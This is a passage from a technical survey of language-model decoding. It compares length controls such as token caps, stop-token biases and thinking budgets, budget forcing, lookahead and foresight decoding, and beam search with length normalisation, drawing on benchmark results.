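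Quantization also changes the token probabilities that most stopping rules use. The changes were largest where entropy was high, and at those points the quantized models were more likely to write words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". DEER pauses at such words, so it would probe a quantized model more often. A threshold tuned on the original model may also work less well on the quantized one, although the probabilities changed less at low entropy, where most rules end the reasoning. Until someone tests this directly, setting the threshold on the quantized model is safer.

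Lotfi and colleagues instead penalized the logits of those words. This shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% while preserving or improving accuracy, across five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three quantization methods. The method needs no probes or trial answers, and the model still ends its reasoning on its own.

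## Setting minimum and maximum lengths

With early exit, the length of the reasoning depends on signals from the model. Often, though, the length is known in advance, because a form allows 300 words, a service has to reply within seconds, or a client has ordered a 5,000-word report. The table lists five controls that can impose such a length, roughly in order of how much they interfere with the text. In the table, t is the number of tokens written so far.

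| Control | Change to the logits |
|---|---|
| Length stated in the prompt | None. The request only becomes part of the context |
| Token cap of b | None. The program ends the output when t = b |
| Length-dependent bias | Adds β(t) to the stop token's logit |
| Minimum length of m | Sets the stop token's logit to −∞ while t < m |
| Thinking budget of B | Sets every logit except the end-of-thinking token's to −∞ after B tokens of reasoning |

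### Asking for a length

A request for 500 words works only as well as the model can judge how much it has written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested this with 26 models and 10,800 prompts in English and Chinese. The prompts asked for answers, summaries, reasoning and creative writing of 16 to 8,192 words, either exactly, at most or at least. For exact targets, the score depends on the relative deviation D, which is the actual length minus the target, divided by the target:

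Score = 100 × e^(5D) if D < 0, and 100 × e^(−2D) if D ≥ 0

If the target is 1,000 words, a text of 1,200 words scores 67 and a text of 800 words scores only 37. Zhang and colleagues penalise short texts more because a user can delete extra words more easily than add missing ones. Averaged over all lengths, five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Average deviation from exact target | Score, exact | Score, at most | Score, at least |
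|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 19% | 57.6 | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | 102% | 31.9 | 84.1 | 79.0 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on exact targets. Upper limits were much easier, since any short text meets them. Long texts were the hardest, and no model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more. LongWriter, a version of Llama trained to write long texts, beat the original by 22 points at 8,192 words but did worse on average. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of outputs ended early or were refusals.

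When Zhang and colleagues had the models add a word count to their texts, the counts were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave counts that matched the target even when the text was a different length. Reasoning models could draft a text, count its words and revise it, but this helped only with short targets.

These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current ones perform. *Length Value Model* (2026) has since adapted the benchmark to count tokens instead of words, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Newer evidence shows that a length limit can make a model leave out useful content. *MA-Bench* (2026) scores planning briefs against a list of points that they should contain. Removing a 3,000-word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 0.485 to 0.562 and tripled the length of its briefs. However, the limit forces the model to choose what matters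 most, which may be what the reader wants.

Requesting a length in the prompt gives even less control over how long a model reasons. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5-4B that it had a budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens for competition mathematics. It averaged about 23,400 tokens with either budget, and 27,300 when the prompt gave no budget.

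A model can also keep to the wording of a limit without using fewer tokens. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and tried several ways to control how long it reasoned. When they limited the number of steps, with each step meant to take about 100 tokens, the model wrote either a few long steps or many short ones, so the total stayed about the same.

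### Capping the number of tokens

A token cap is always enforced, but it isn't part of the context, so the model writes as if there were no limit. The text doesn't build towards an ending and usually breaks off mid-sentence. A JSON object ends with its closing bracket, so cutting off even one token makes the whole object invalid, while a format with one record per line loses only the last record. Stating the desired length in the prompt and setting the cap well above it gives the model a chance to finish, and the cap still guards against loops.

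Reasoning models have a further problem if the reasoning and the answer share one cap, because the reasoning can use up all the tokens before the answer begins. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Coupling Tax* by running Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or answer directly, on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with greedy decoding.

| Cap | Reasoning finished | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
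|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1.4% | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| 512 tokens | 37.4% | 56.9% | 93.1% |

Reasoning caught up with direct answers only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per problem and direct answers used 153. On MATH-500, the harder set, direct answers still scored higher at that cap, with 68.4% against 54.8% for reasoning.

To see where the loss comes from, let F be the share of outputs that finish under the cap, a the accuracy of those outputs and c the accuracy of the ones that the cap cuts off. Then

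Accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × c

At 512 tokens, accuracy is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. Nearly all the mistakes come from the cut-off outputs. These still score above zero because the evaluation program accepts a number from unfinished working if it finds no final answer. The formula can't predict accuracy at a higher cap without new measurements, because easy problems finish first and the 99.0% may not hold for the harder ones that finish later.

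Nie and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy. With a 512-token cap, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 95.5% to 18.4%, because less than 1% of its reasoning chains finished. The 27B model is from a newer generation than the 8B one, so size may not be the only cause. Still, a cap that suits one model won't necessarily suit another.

### Raising the stop token's logit as the text grows

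A bias on the stop token can make an ending more likely without fixing its exact position. The simplest version is zero up to a token position t₀ and then rises by a constant s per token:

z′ = z + s × max(0, t − t₀)

Adding β to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e^β. Suppose the stop token has a probability of 5% at the end of a paragraph and 0.001% at each position inside a sentence, and the program samples without truncation. With t₀ = 800 and s = 0.02, the effect is:

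| Position | Bias | Chance of stopping at a paragraph end | Chance of cutting a 30-token sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 0 | 5% | 0.03% |
| About 950 | 3 | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 1,100 | 6 | 95% | 11% |
| About 1,200 | 8 | 99% | 59% |

The last column treats the bias as constant within the sentence. With a gradual rise, the text reaches several paragraph ends where it can stop before the bias is strong enough to cut sentences. A steep rise behaves much like a cap. If the program applies top-p or min-p after the bias, it usually removes the stop token inside sentences, so the bias must grow larger before it cuts them. A bias with no upper limit eventually ends any loop, as a growing frequency penalty does, provided the program applies the bias before truncation.

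The bias changes when the text ends but doesn't help the model plan an ending. The entropy-gated processor, which combined such a ramp with an uncertainty signal, cut off more than half of its answers until its designers added a check for complete sentences. A similar check could limit the bias to the ends of sentences or paragraphs.

A bias can also encourage the model to stop before it reaches a hard limit. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) raises the logits of the newline and end-of-thinking tokens once the reasoning has used about 95% of its token budget. If the model still hasn't stopped, the method forces the last two tokens of the budget to be a newline and the end-of-thinking token.

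A length control can also target tokens other than the stop token. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a fixed bias for a Llama model, learned by rewarding shorter answers. The bias raises the logits of 141 tokens, including some that help to end the answer, and lowers those of 4,023, many of which normally begin an explanation, an example or a check. It doesn't depend on how much the model has already written, and it discourages necessary checks as much as unnecessary ones.

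### Forbidding the stop token

A minimum length blocks the stop token, or all of them if a chat model has several, until the text is long enough. The stop token's probability then goes to the other tokens in proportion to their own probabilities. If the stop token had a probability of 0.9 and a paragraph break had 0.04, blocking the stop token raises the paragraph break to 0.4.

Under greedy decoding, blocking the stop token to enforce a minimum length changes nothing until that token ranks first. The output is therefore the complete original answer with more text after it, and the original part isn't planned for a longer piece or developed in more depth. If the original answer left nothing to add, the model will produce filler, start again or loop.

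To test how well models write when they can't stop, Roush and colleagues disabled the stop token and had ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to gpt-oss-120b, write exactly 16,000 tokens of fiction. The prompts asked for complete novels of at least 30,000 words, which is well over 16,000 tokens. gpt-oss-120b also rated passages of about 1,500 tokens on a scale of 1 to 10. An output counted as ending in a loop if, from some point on, at least 80% of its 1,000-token windows consisted largely of repeated 32-token sequences. The table gives the results at temperature 1, with 80 outputs per row.

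| Selection rule | Ended in a loop | Rating of first passage | Rating of last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 41% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Top-k 50 | 56% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 95% | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 97% | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 100% | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. The rating fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. Top-k and sampling without truncation looped much less, but their last passages were hardly better, so looping alone can't explain the drop.

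The DRY test supports this. On eight of the ten models, Roush and colleagues added DRY and compared the average rating over the whole text:

| Truncation rule | Loops | Loops with DRY | Rating | Rating with DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 95% | 38% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 97% | 34% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 100% | 27% | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Two other truncation rules gave similar results. DRY removed most of the loops but never changed the rating by more than 0.2 points. The text that replaced the loops was more varied but about equally poor.

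A higher temperature didn't help either. At temperature 2, outputs with top-p no longer looped, but they were nonsense from the first passage and scored 1.0. Top-nσ kept its quality but still looped in 75% of outputs from the eight models. Always keeping at least two candidate tokens reduced looping to 2% of outputs, and the average rating stayed at about 3.3. The same change made coding agents much worse, because it sometimes allowed a wrong token where a command had to be exact.

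Six newer models of up to 122 billion parameters started better, but their scores fell from around 7 for the first passages to about 4 for the last. With the five truncation rules other than top-k, 56% to 81% of their outputs ended in a loop. No people rated the texts. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the ten models that wrote them, but a second judge, GLM-4.5-Air, ranked the combinations of rule and temperature almost identically.

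Letting the model stop and then asking for more works better than blocking the stop token. Roush and colleagues added a user message that read "Continue." whenever a model stopped, up to the same total of 16,000 tokens. With top-p at temperature 1, the loop rate was 50%, compared with 95% when the stop token was blocked. The last passages scored between 3.8 and 4.5 across the different rules, up from about 2.5. This test didn't include gpt-oss-120b, so the two methods were compared on slightly different sets of models.

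Quality was even better when the models chose the length themselves. On prompts that asked for at least 2,000 words, 90% to 93% of the outputs with truncation had no lasting loop and were coherent in every rated passage. No combination of settings exceeded 31% in the forced outputs. The texts also differed in length and subject, so forcing doesn't account for the whole gap. For a long report, asking for one section at a time is better than setting a high minimum length.

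### Closing the reasoning and asking for an answer

A thinking budget caps the reasoning but leaves room for the answer. Unlike early exit, it closes every chain at the same length, regardless of the state of the answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a simple implementation in which the program counts the reasoning tokens and, when the count reaches the budget, sets every logit except the end-of-thinking token's to minus infinity. The model then writes its answer normally. If the chat format already opens the reasoning in the prompt, the program must start counting immediately. If it instead waits for the model to generate the opening marker, it never starts counting and the budget has no effect.

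Muennighoff and colleagues called this technique budget forcing and optionally added "Final Answer:" after the end-of-thinking token. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the program instead inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, explaining that the user's time is limited and that the model must now answer from its thinking so far, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The ability to answer from unfinished reasoning emerged without specific training, after the Qwen team trained one model both to reason first and to answer directly.

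Forcing an answer helps most when the model would otherwise run out of tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B with and without a forced answer on 60 problems from the AIME competition. Both versions had the same total token limit, but the forced version reserved the last 120 tokens for the answer.

| Total allowance | Ordinary decoding | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,216 tokens | 0.6% | 9.4% |
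| 8,312 tokens | 5.6% | 21.7% |
| 16,504 tokens | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 32,888 tokens | 65.0% | 69.4% |

On GPQA, forcing the model to answer after about 4,000 tokens raised accuracy by 56 points. Some of that gain must come from guessing, because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time and an unfinished reasoning chain scores zero. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing can't explain much of the gain there.

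A forced answer is particularly useful for strongly compressed models, which often fail to finish. *ThinkBit* (2026) gives MATH-500 results for Qwen3-1.7B at its original 16-bit precision and in a 2-bit version called Q2_K:

| Reasoning before the answer | 16-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer after 1,000 tokens | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| Forced answer after 4,000 tokens | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| Forced answer after 16,000 tokens | 90.0% | 41.4% |
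| No forced answer, limit of 32,000 | 90.2% | 27.8% |

The 16-bit model benefited from more reasoning. The 2-bit model gained almost nothing after the first 1,000 tokens and lost about 14 points without a forced answer.

Some small models need a token budget even at full precision. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ended their reasoning on some prompts. The evaluation therefore used a budget of 32,000 tokens, which the report calls generous but arbitrary.

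A model that reasons before answering needs enough tokens set aside for the answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues reserved 16 tokens for a GPQA answer and 1,024 for a program. Nie and colleagues instead passed unfinished reasoning to a second run of the model with reasoning switched off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B solved 74.0% of the problems this way with 4,096 tokens of reasoning, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared a cap of 4,096. The second run had extra tokens for the answer, so the totals were not equal. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) made a more unequal comparison. Ending the reasoning after 512 tokens and then allowing another 1,500 tokens clearly reduced cut-off outputs in 9 of 12 tests, but the comparison model had only 512 tokens in total. The larger allowance alone might explain much of the reduction.

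A token budget that is too small substantially lowers performance on tasks that need long reasoning. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams whose members have different information and limited ways to share it. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit on reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, the small budget led teams to act more often but not more accurately. The number of episodes that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41, while the number of wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

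### Prolonging the reasoning

Budget forcing can also make a model reason for longer. When the model is about to produce the end-of-thinking token, the program blocks it and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

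On AIME 2024, this raised the model's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. Accuracy stopped rising when the program had blocked the ending six times, and too much blocking could lead to loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, blocking the ending twice in each case:

| Appended text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
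|---|---|---|---|
| Ending not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Blocking the ending without adding a word lowered accuracy on two of the three tests. Adding "Wait" worked best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

Work from 2026 gives less reason to extend reasoning this way. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two 32-billion-parameter models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems:

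| Budget | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain came before 8,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the easiest problems needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500. Zhou and colleagues concluded that too much reasoning makes models abandon correct answers. They read 80 cases in which a model had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer.

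Such reversals clearly happen, but the evidence that they lower overall accuracy is weaker. The levelling-off in accuracy is more credible than the decline. After 12,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by the equivalent of about half a problem. The paper's counts of changed answers also don't fit its accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, it lists 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, yet accuracy was about a point higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000.

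Two other studies found small gains. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) repeatedly prompted Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to wait and continue thinking. Accuracy rose modestly in mathematics but fell on FrontierScience, a science test. The answer rarely changed after the first few turns, and later turns became highly repetitive. Zavidnyi and colleagues appended "Wait" up to four times to the reasoning of a Qwen3.5-4B model that they had trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The model used about 2,600 more tokens per problem, and its accuracy rose by 5.0 points on programming and 2.7 on GPQA but didn't change on AIME. It had learned to reason briefly, so other models might gain more.

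## Looking ahead before choosing a token

Blocking the stop token or appending "Wait" keeps a model writing, but each choice still depends only on the text so far. Some decoders also consider tokens that might come later. Lookahead decoding guesses later tokens to generate the same output faster. Foresight decoding estimates how the text would continue after each possible token, and picks a different token if its continuation looks better.

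### The same text in fewer steps

In ordinary decoding, a graphics processor spends much of each step loading the model's weights from memory, so most of its capacity for arithmetic stays idle. Fu, Bailis and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding*, used this spare capacity to let the model guess its own future tokens. Each step does two jobs at once:

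1. The model predicts tokens for several later positions in parallel, using its earlier guesses for the positions in between. Many guesses are wrong for their position, but short runs of them often fit somewhere later, so the program stores these runs in a pool.
2. The program takes the runs that begin with the latest token of the text. In a single pass, the model computes its own choice after every token of each run. The program accepts guessed tokens for as long as they match those choices.

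Suppose the text ends with "once" and the pool contains "once upon a time". One pass gives the model's choices after "once", "once upon" and "once upon a". If these are "upon", "a" and "midnight", the pool's first two guesses are right. The program appends both, then adds "midnight", the model's own choice after "once upon a", so the step produces three tokens. If the first guess had been wrong, the step would still have produced one token, as ordinary decoding does.

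Under greedy decoding, the text is therefore the same, token for token, as it would be without the method. Under sampling, a modified check preserves the probabilities. Length and repetition shouldn't change either, so text that would loop still does, but is generated faster. Fu and colleagues compared summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without the method, using ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. On one set of news articles, both versions scored 37.79 under greedy decoding, and they scored 36.53 and 36.55 with sampling.

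The method made Llama 2 and Code Llama models 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as a standard greedy decoder. The gains were largest on code because it is repetitive and easier to predict. With eight processors, generation was up to 4 times as fast on one code task. But the recommended setting for a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 120 times the usual computation to each step. This takes little extra time only if the processor would otherwise be idle, so a server that handles many requests together may become slower.

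*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies lookahead decoding to a model divided between a local machine and a distant server, where every step has to wait for the network. The method produced 1.2 to 1.6 tokens per step, but on the slower connection it raised the speed only from about 8 tokens per second to between 8 and 9.

### Scoring a choice by what follows

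Foresight decoding gives each candidate a a score with two parts:

score(a) = s(a) + h(a)

Here, s is the log-probability of the text up to and including the candidate, and h is an estimate of how good the continuation will be. The formula comes from A-star search, a route-finding method from 1968 that adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left. A candidate can be a single token or a whole step of reasoning.

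Suppose a train leaves at 14:50 and takes 85 minutes, and a model has to work out when it arrives. The model considers two first steps. Let h be the log-probability of the most likely next step.

| First step | Probability | Probability of best next step | s | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 85 to the minutes, giving 14:135 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.51 | −1.61 | −2.12 |
| Split 85 minutes into 1 hour and 25 minutes | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −1.14 |

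Greedy decoding takes the first option. The model then has low confidence in how to convert 14:135 into a time, and its most likely answer might be 15:35, which is wrong. The score favours the second option, which leads easily to 16:15, but only because the model has higher confidence on the right path. If it had been highly confident in 15:35, the same formula would have favoured the wrong path.

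### Looking for required words

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to texts that must contain certain words. The method extends each candidate by a few tokens and raises its score according to how probable a missing required word becomes in the extension. If a sentence must contain "snow", for example, the method can prefer "winter" to the more probable "summer", because "snow" is more likely to follow "winter".

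In one test, an unmodified GPT-2 had to write questions containing given keywords. Adding lookahead to the search raised the share of keywords that appeared from 90.6% to 100%, and the average human rating from 2.51 to 2.76 on a three-point scale. In a related task, looking 5 to 7 tokens ahead worked best. Looking further ahead made the results worse, probably because distant text is hard to predict.

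The method also works without required words, in which case h is based on the probability of the extension. Lu and colleagues tested this version on short everyday stories, using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task. People rated 100 stories per method. The last column gives the number of different four-token sequences across the test set.

| Method | Overall rating | Different sequences |
|---|---|---|
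| Beam search | 2.32 | 41,910 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 2.63 | 43,120 |
| Top-k sampling | 2.15 | 56,620 |
| Top-k sampling with lookahead | 2.47 | 56,630 |

Lookahead improved the ratings of both methods, but beam search still produced much less varied stories than sampling. The stories were only a few sentences long, so they are weak evidence of how lookahead would perform on chapters or reports. Lookahead also requires much more computation, since extending five candidates by five tokens takes 25 additional predictions for every token kept.

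### Simulating steps of reasoning

Later methods look ahead by whole steps. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, introduced Predictive-Decoding, which repeats three operations:

1. The model writes K possible continuations, each consisting of the next step and a few more.
2. The program gives each continuation a weight of exp(P / τ), where P is its probability under the model and τ controls how strongly the probability counts.
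3. It draws one continuation in proportion to the weights, keeps only the first step and discards the rest.

In the train example, the two-step continuations have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.32. If the model has written each one once and τ is 0.1, the weights are 3.3 and 24.5, so the better first step has an 88% chance of being chosen.

One reason to look ahead is that an error may not be detectable from token probabilities when it is made. In Llama-3-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems, the first wrong step was typically about as probable as a correct one, and the difference appeared only a few steps later. Ma and colleagues also found a noticeably more probable solution than the greedy one for 76.5% of the wrong answers. But the same was true of 57.3% of the correct answers, so a short-sighted choice often does no harm.

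They then compared methods on two sets of mathematics problems, which Llama-3-8B solved by writing short programs. Majority voting has the model solve each problem eight times and takes the most common answer.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 71.3% | 29.7% | 1 |
| Majority voting | 80.9% | 31.8% | 8 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 78.5% | 34.0% | 22 |
| Beam search | 78.4% | 34.4% | 64 |

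Predictive-Decoding matched beam search with a third of the computation, but majority voting did better with less computation on the easier problems. On code, Predictive-Decoding raised Llama-3-8B's score on HumanEval from 44.3% to 57.3% but lowered DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 38.6% to 34.0%. The largest gain was in simulated household tasks, where an early mistake can be hard to undo. Llama-3.1-70B's success rate on these tasks rose from 19.4% to 44.0%, with about 52 times the computation.

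Scoring by probability alone can favour a mistake that the model is sure about. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Decoding*, therefore added a second signal, which is whether different simulated futures agree. Their method usually keeps four partial solutions and tries four next steps for each. It discards the least probable steps, simulates what follows the others, and calculates two values:

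- The advantage A is the average log-probability per token of the simulated future, minus the same value from the previous step.
- The alignment C is the share of all simulated futures that fall into the same group, where the program groups futures by similar wording.

The program converts the advantages and the alignments into shares, using a softmax at temperature 0.6 for each, and adds each candidate's two shares to get its score. For example, if four candidates remain, one might have an advantage of 0.3 and a future unlike the others, which gives it an alignment of 0.25. The other three might each have an advantage of 0.1 and similar futures, which gives them an alignment of 0.75. The first candidate then scores 0.32 + 0.13 = 0.45, and each of the others scores 0.23 + 0.29 = 0.52, because their agreement outweighs the first candidate's higher confidence. Once at least 70% of the futures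 agree, as three of the four do here, the program can stop simulating and let the model finish normally.

Xu and colleagues averaged accuracy over six reasoning tests. They also ran a version that simulated no futures and judged each step only by its own probability.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Computation | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 44.9% | 1 | 40.7% | 1 |
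| φ-Decoding without simulation | 56.6% | 9 | 41.5% | 15 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 57.0% | 51 | 43.1% | 58 |
| φ-Decoding | 59.5% | 48 | 47.6% | 44 |

On Llama, most of the gain came from comparing several next steps, and simulating future steps added only 3 points for five times the computation. On Mistral, nearly all of the gain came from the simulation. Because simulation may add little, the version without it is worth testing first.

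Foresight can also harm a model that already reasons at length. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 37.8% with ordinary decoding, 46.7% with φ-Decoding and 20.0% with Predictive-Decoding. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain from φ-Decoding is fewer than three problems, but the loss from Predictive-Decoding is about twice as large.

*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced φ-Decoding's two signals with one, the expected rise in the model's confidence about the future. The method drops a partial solution when it falls too far behind the best one, and stops simulating when no next step is expected to bring an improvement. It was more accurate than earlier methods on six reasoning tests and needed less computation. In the theory behind it, the expected quality of good reasoning rises over time, but when the paper checked this, the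 average change was negative even for correct solutions (−0.458, compared with −1.027 for wrong ones). The signal may separate good paths from bad ones without fitting the theory.

### Favouring probable texts as a whole

Another approach takes the future into account without scoring individual steps. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples whole texts in proportion to their probability raised to a power α greater than 1, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six complete texts, each with a probability of 0.1, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, so A is picked 69% of the time. Setting α = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete texts instead. The six texts starting with A then total 0.06, compared with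 0.16 for the one starting with B, so B is picked 73% of the time.

The original method was about ten times slower than ordinary decoding because it revised the text repeatedly. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several texts in parallel instead and comes close to normal speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also avoids the repeated revisions. All three papers are about reasoning. In open-ended writing, the preference for a single highly probable future could be a drawback, because a repetitive loop is one such future.

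### Few tests on long text

Nearly all the evidence on lookahead from 2025 and 2026 concerns reasoning tasks, where a program can check the final answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) likewise reviews mainly applications in mathematics, logic and agents. Few studies test lookahead directly on long writing, although He and colleagues included a lookahead method in their VOLTBench comparison. In Alyosify and colleagues' survey of shortening methods, lookahead did not select content better than truncation did.

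The exceptions mostly come from fiction, and they search over plot events or sentences instead of tokens. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on branches that have scored well so far. *COS(M+O)S* (2025) applies it to story plots. Even before any fine-tuning, the best estimated plot quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of search rounds, so each doubling of the rounds added about the same amount. *BiT-MCTS* (2026) starts a Chinese story from its climax and searches for events that lead up to it and follow from it. Its stories were much longer than those of other methods and received better ratings, but no experiment separated the effect of length from that of the search. *AlphaContext* (2026) searches sentence by sentence within an outline, and a language model scores the results for quality and invented content.

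A search that relies on such scores can overestimate the quality of the continuation it chooses. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) explains that choosing the highest of many inexact scores also selects for errors that raise the score. If 16 continuations are equally good and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will seem about 1.8 points better than it is, on average. A wider search increases this overestimate and can lead to worse choices. When estimated quality rises with more searching, as in the plot experiment, readers who didn't guide the search therefore need to confirm the improvement.

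Long documents are also far longer than any simulation that is practical to run. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) makes this point about models trained to predict several tokens at once, but it applies equally to lookahead. An outline can show that chapter 3 has already used the plot meant for chapter 9, which a five-sentence simulation can't. This may be why two of the three fiction methods fix an outline or a climax before they search.

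### Beam search and short output

Beam search is the oldest method related to these. It corresponds to h = 0 in the general formula because it compares partial texts only by their probability so far.

Lookahead that searches for the most probable text is biased towards short output, as any such search is. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured the size of this bias in translation. Each added token lowers the score of a partial translation, so a program can discard any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. This allowed them to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English test sentences.

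| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. An empty translation requires only one choice, the stop token, while a longer translation's probability shrinks with each token. If a proper translation has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.6 in a million, so an empty translation would be more probable even if the stop token had only a one-in-a-million chance at the start. For almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find these most probable translations. When it kept more partial texts, it came closer to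 finding them, and its translations became too short.

A minimum length didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the minimum.

The usual correction, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The invented examples below show its effect. In the last row, the full answer ends in a loop of 180 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

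| Text | Tokens | Log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 4 | −4.0 | −1.00 |
| Full answer | 20 | −12.0 | −0.60 |
| Full answer and loop | 200 | −13.8 | −0.07 |

The short answer scores highest without normalisation. Normalisation removes the penalty for length, so the full answer then scores higher than the short one, but the loop scores highest because normalisation favours text whose tokens are easy to predict.

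Length normalisation did correct the length in translation, where loops are less of a problem. On the part of the test set where exact search was feasible, normalisation raised the average length of its output from 0.74 to 1.03 times that of the human translation, and BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search with 10 partial texts still scored higher, at 37.0, and adding normalisation lowered its score to 36.3. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that such corrections often need retuning when the number of partial texts changes.

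### Probable text can be dull

*Beyond Tokens* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summaries, whose length is fairly predictable, but considers it less suitable for stories and dialogue. A story needs some unlikely words because predictable details add little, and searching harder for probable text removes those unlikely words first. Arora and colleagues found that decoding methods whose entropy more often rose above or fell below the normal band produced text less like human writing, as measured by the automatic metric Mauve (a correlation of −0.92).

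Foresight decoding can fail in the same way if it scores futures by their probability. Suppose one candidate leads to a new idea at a probability of 0.4 per token, while another leads back to an already repeated sentence at 0.99 per token. The average log-probabilities are −0.92 and −0.01, so the score favours the loop. φ-Decoding's alignment signal might not prevent this, because futures that repeat the same sentence also resemble one another. Accuracy on short reasoning problems would hardly reveal this bias. For long writing, h should therefore include something other than probability, such as a penalty for repeated text or a check for missing sections.

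### Beam search against loops in production

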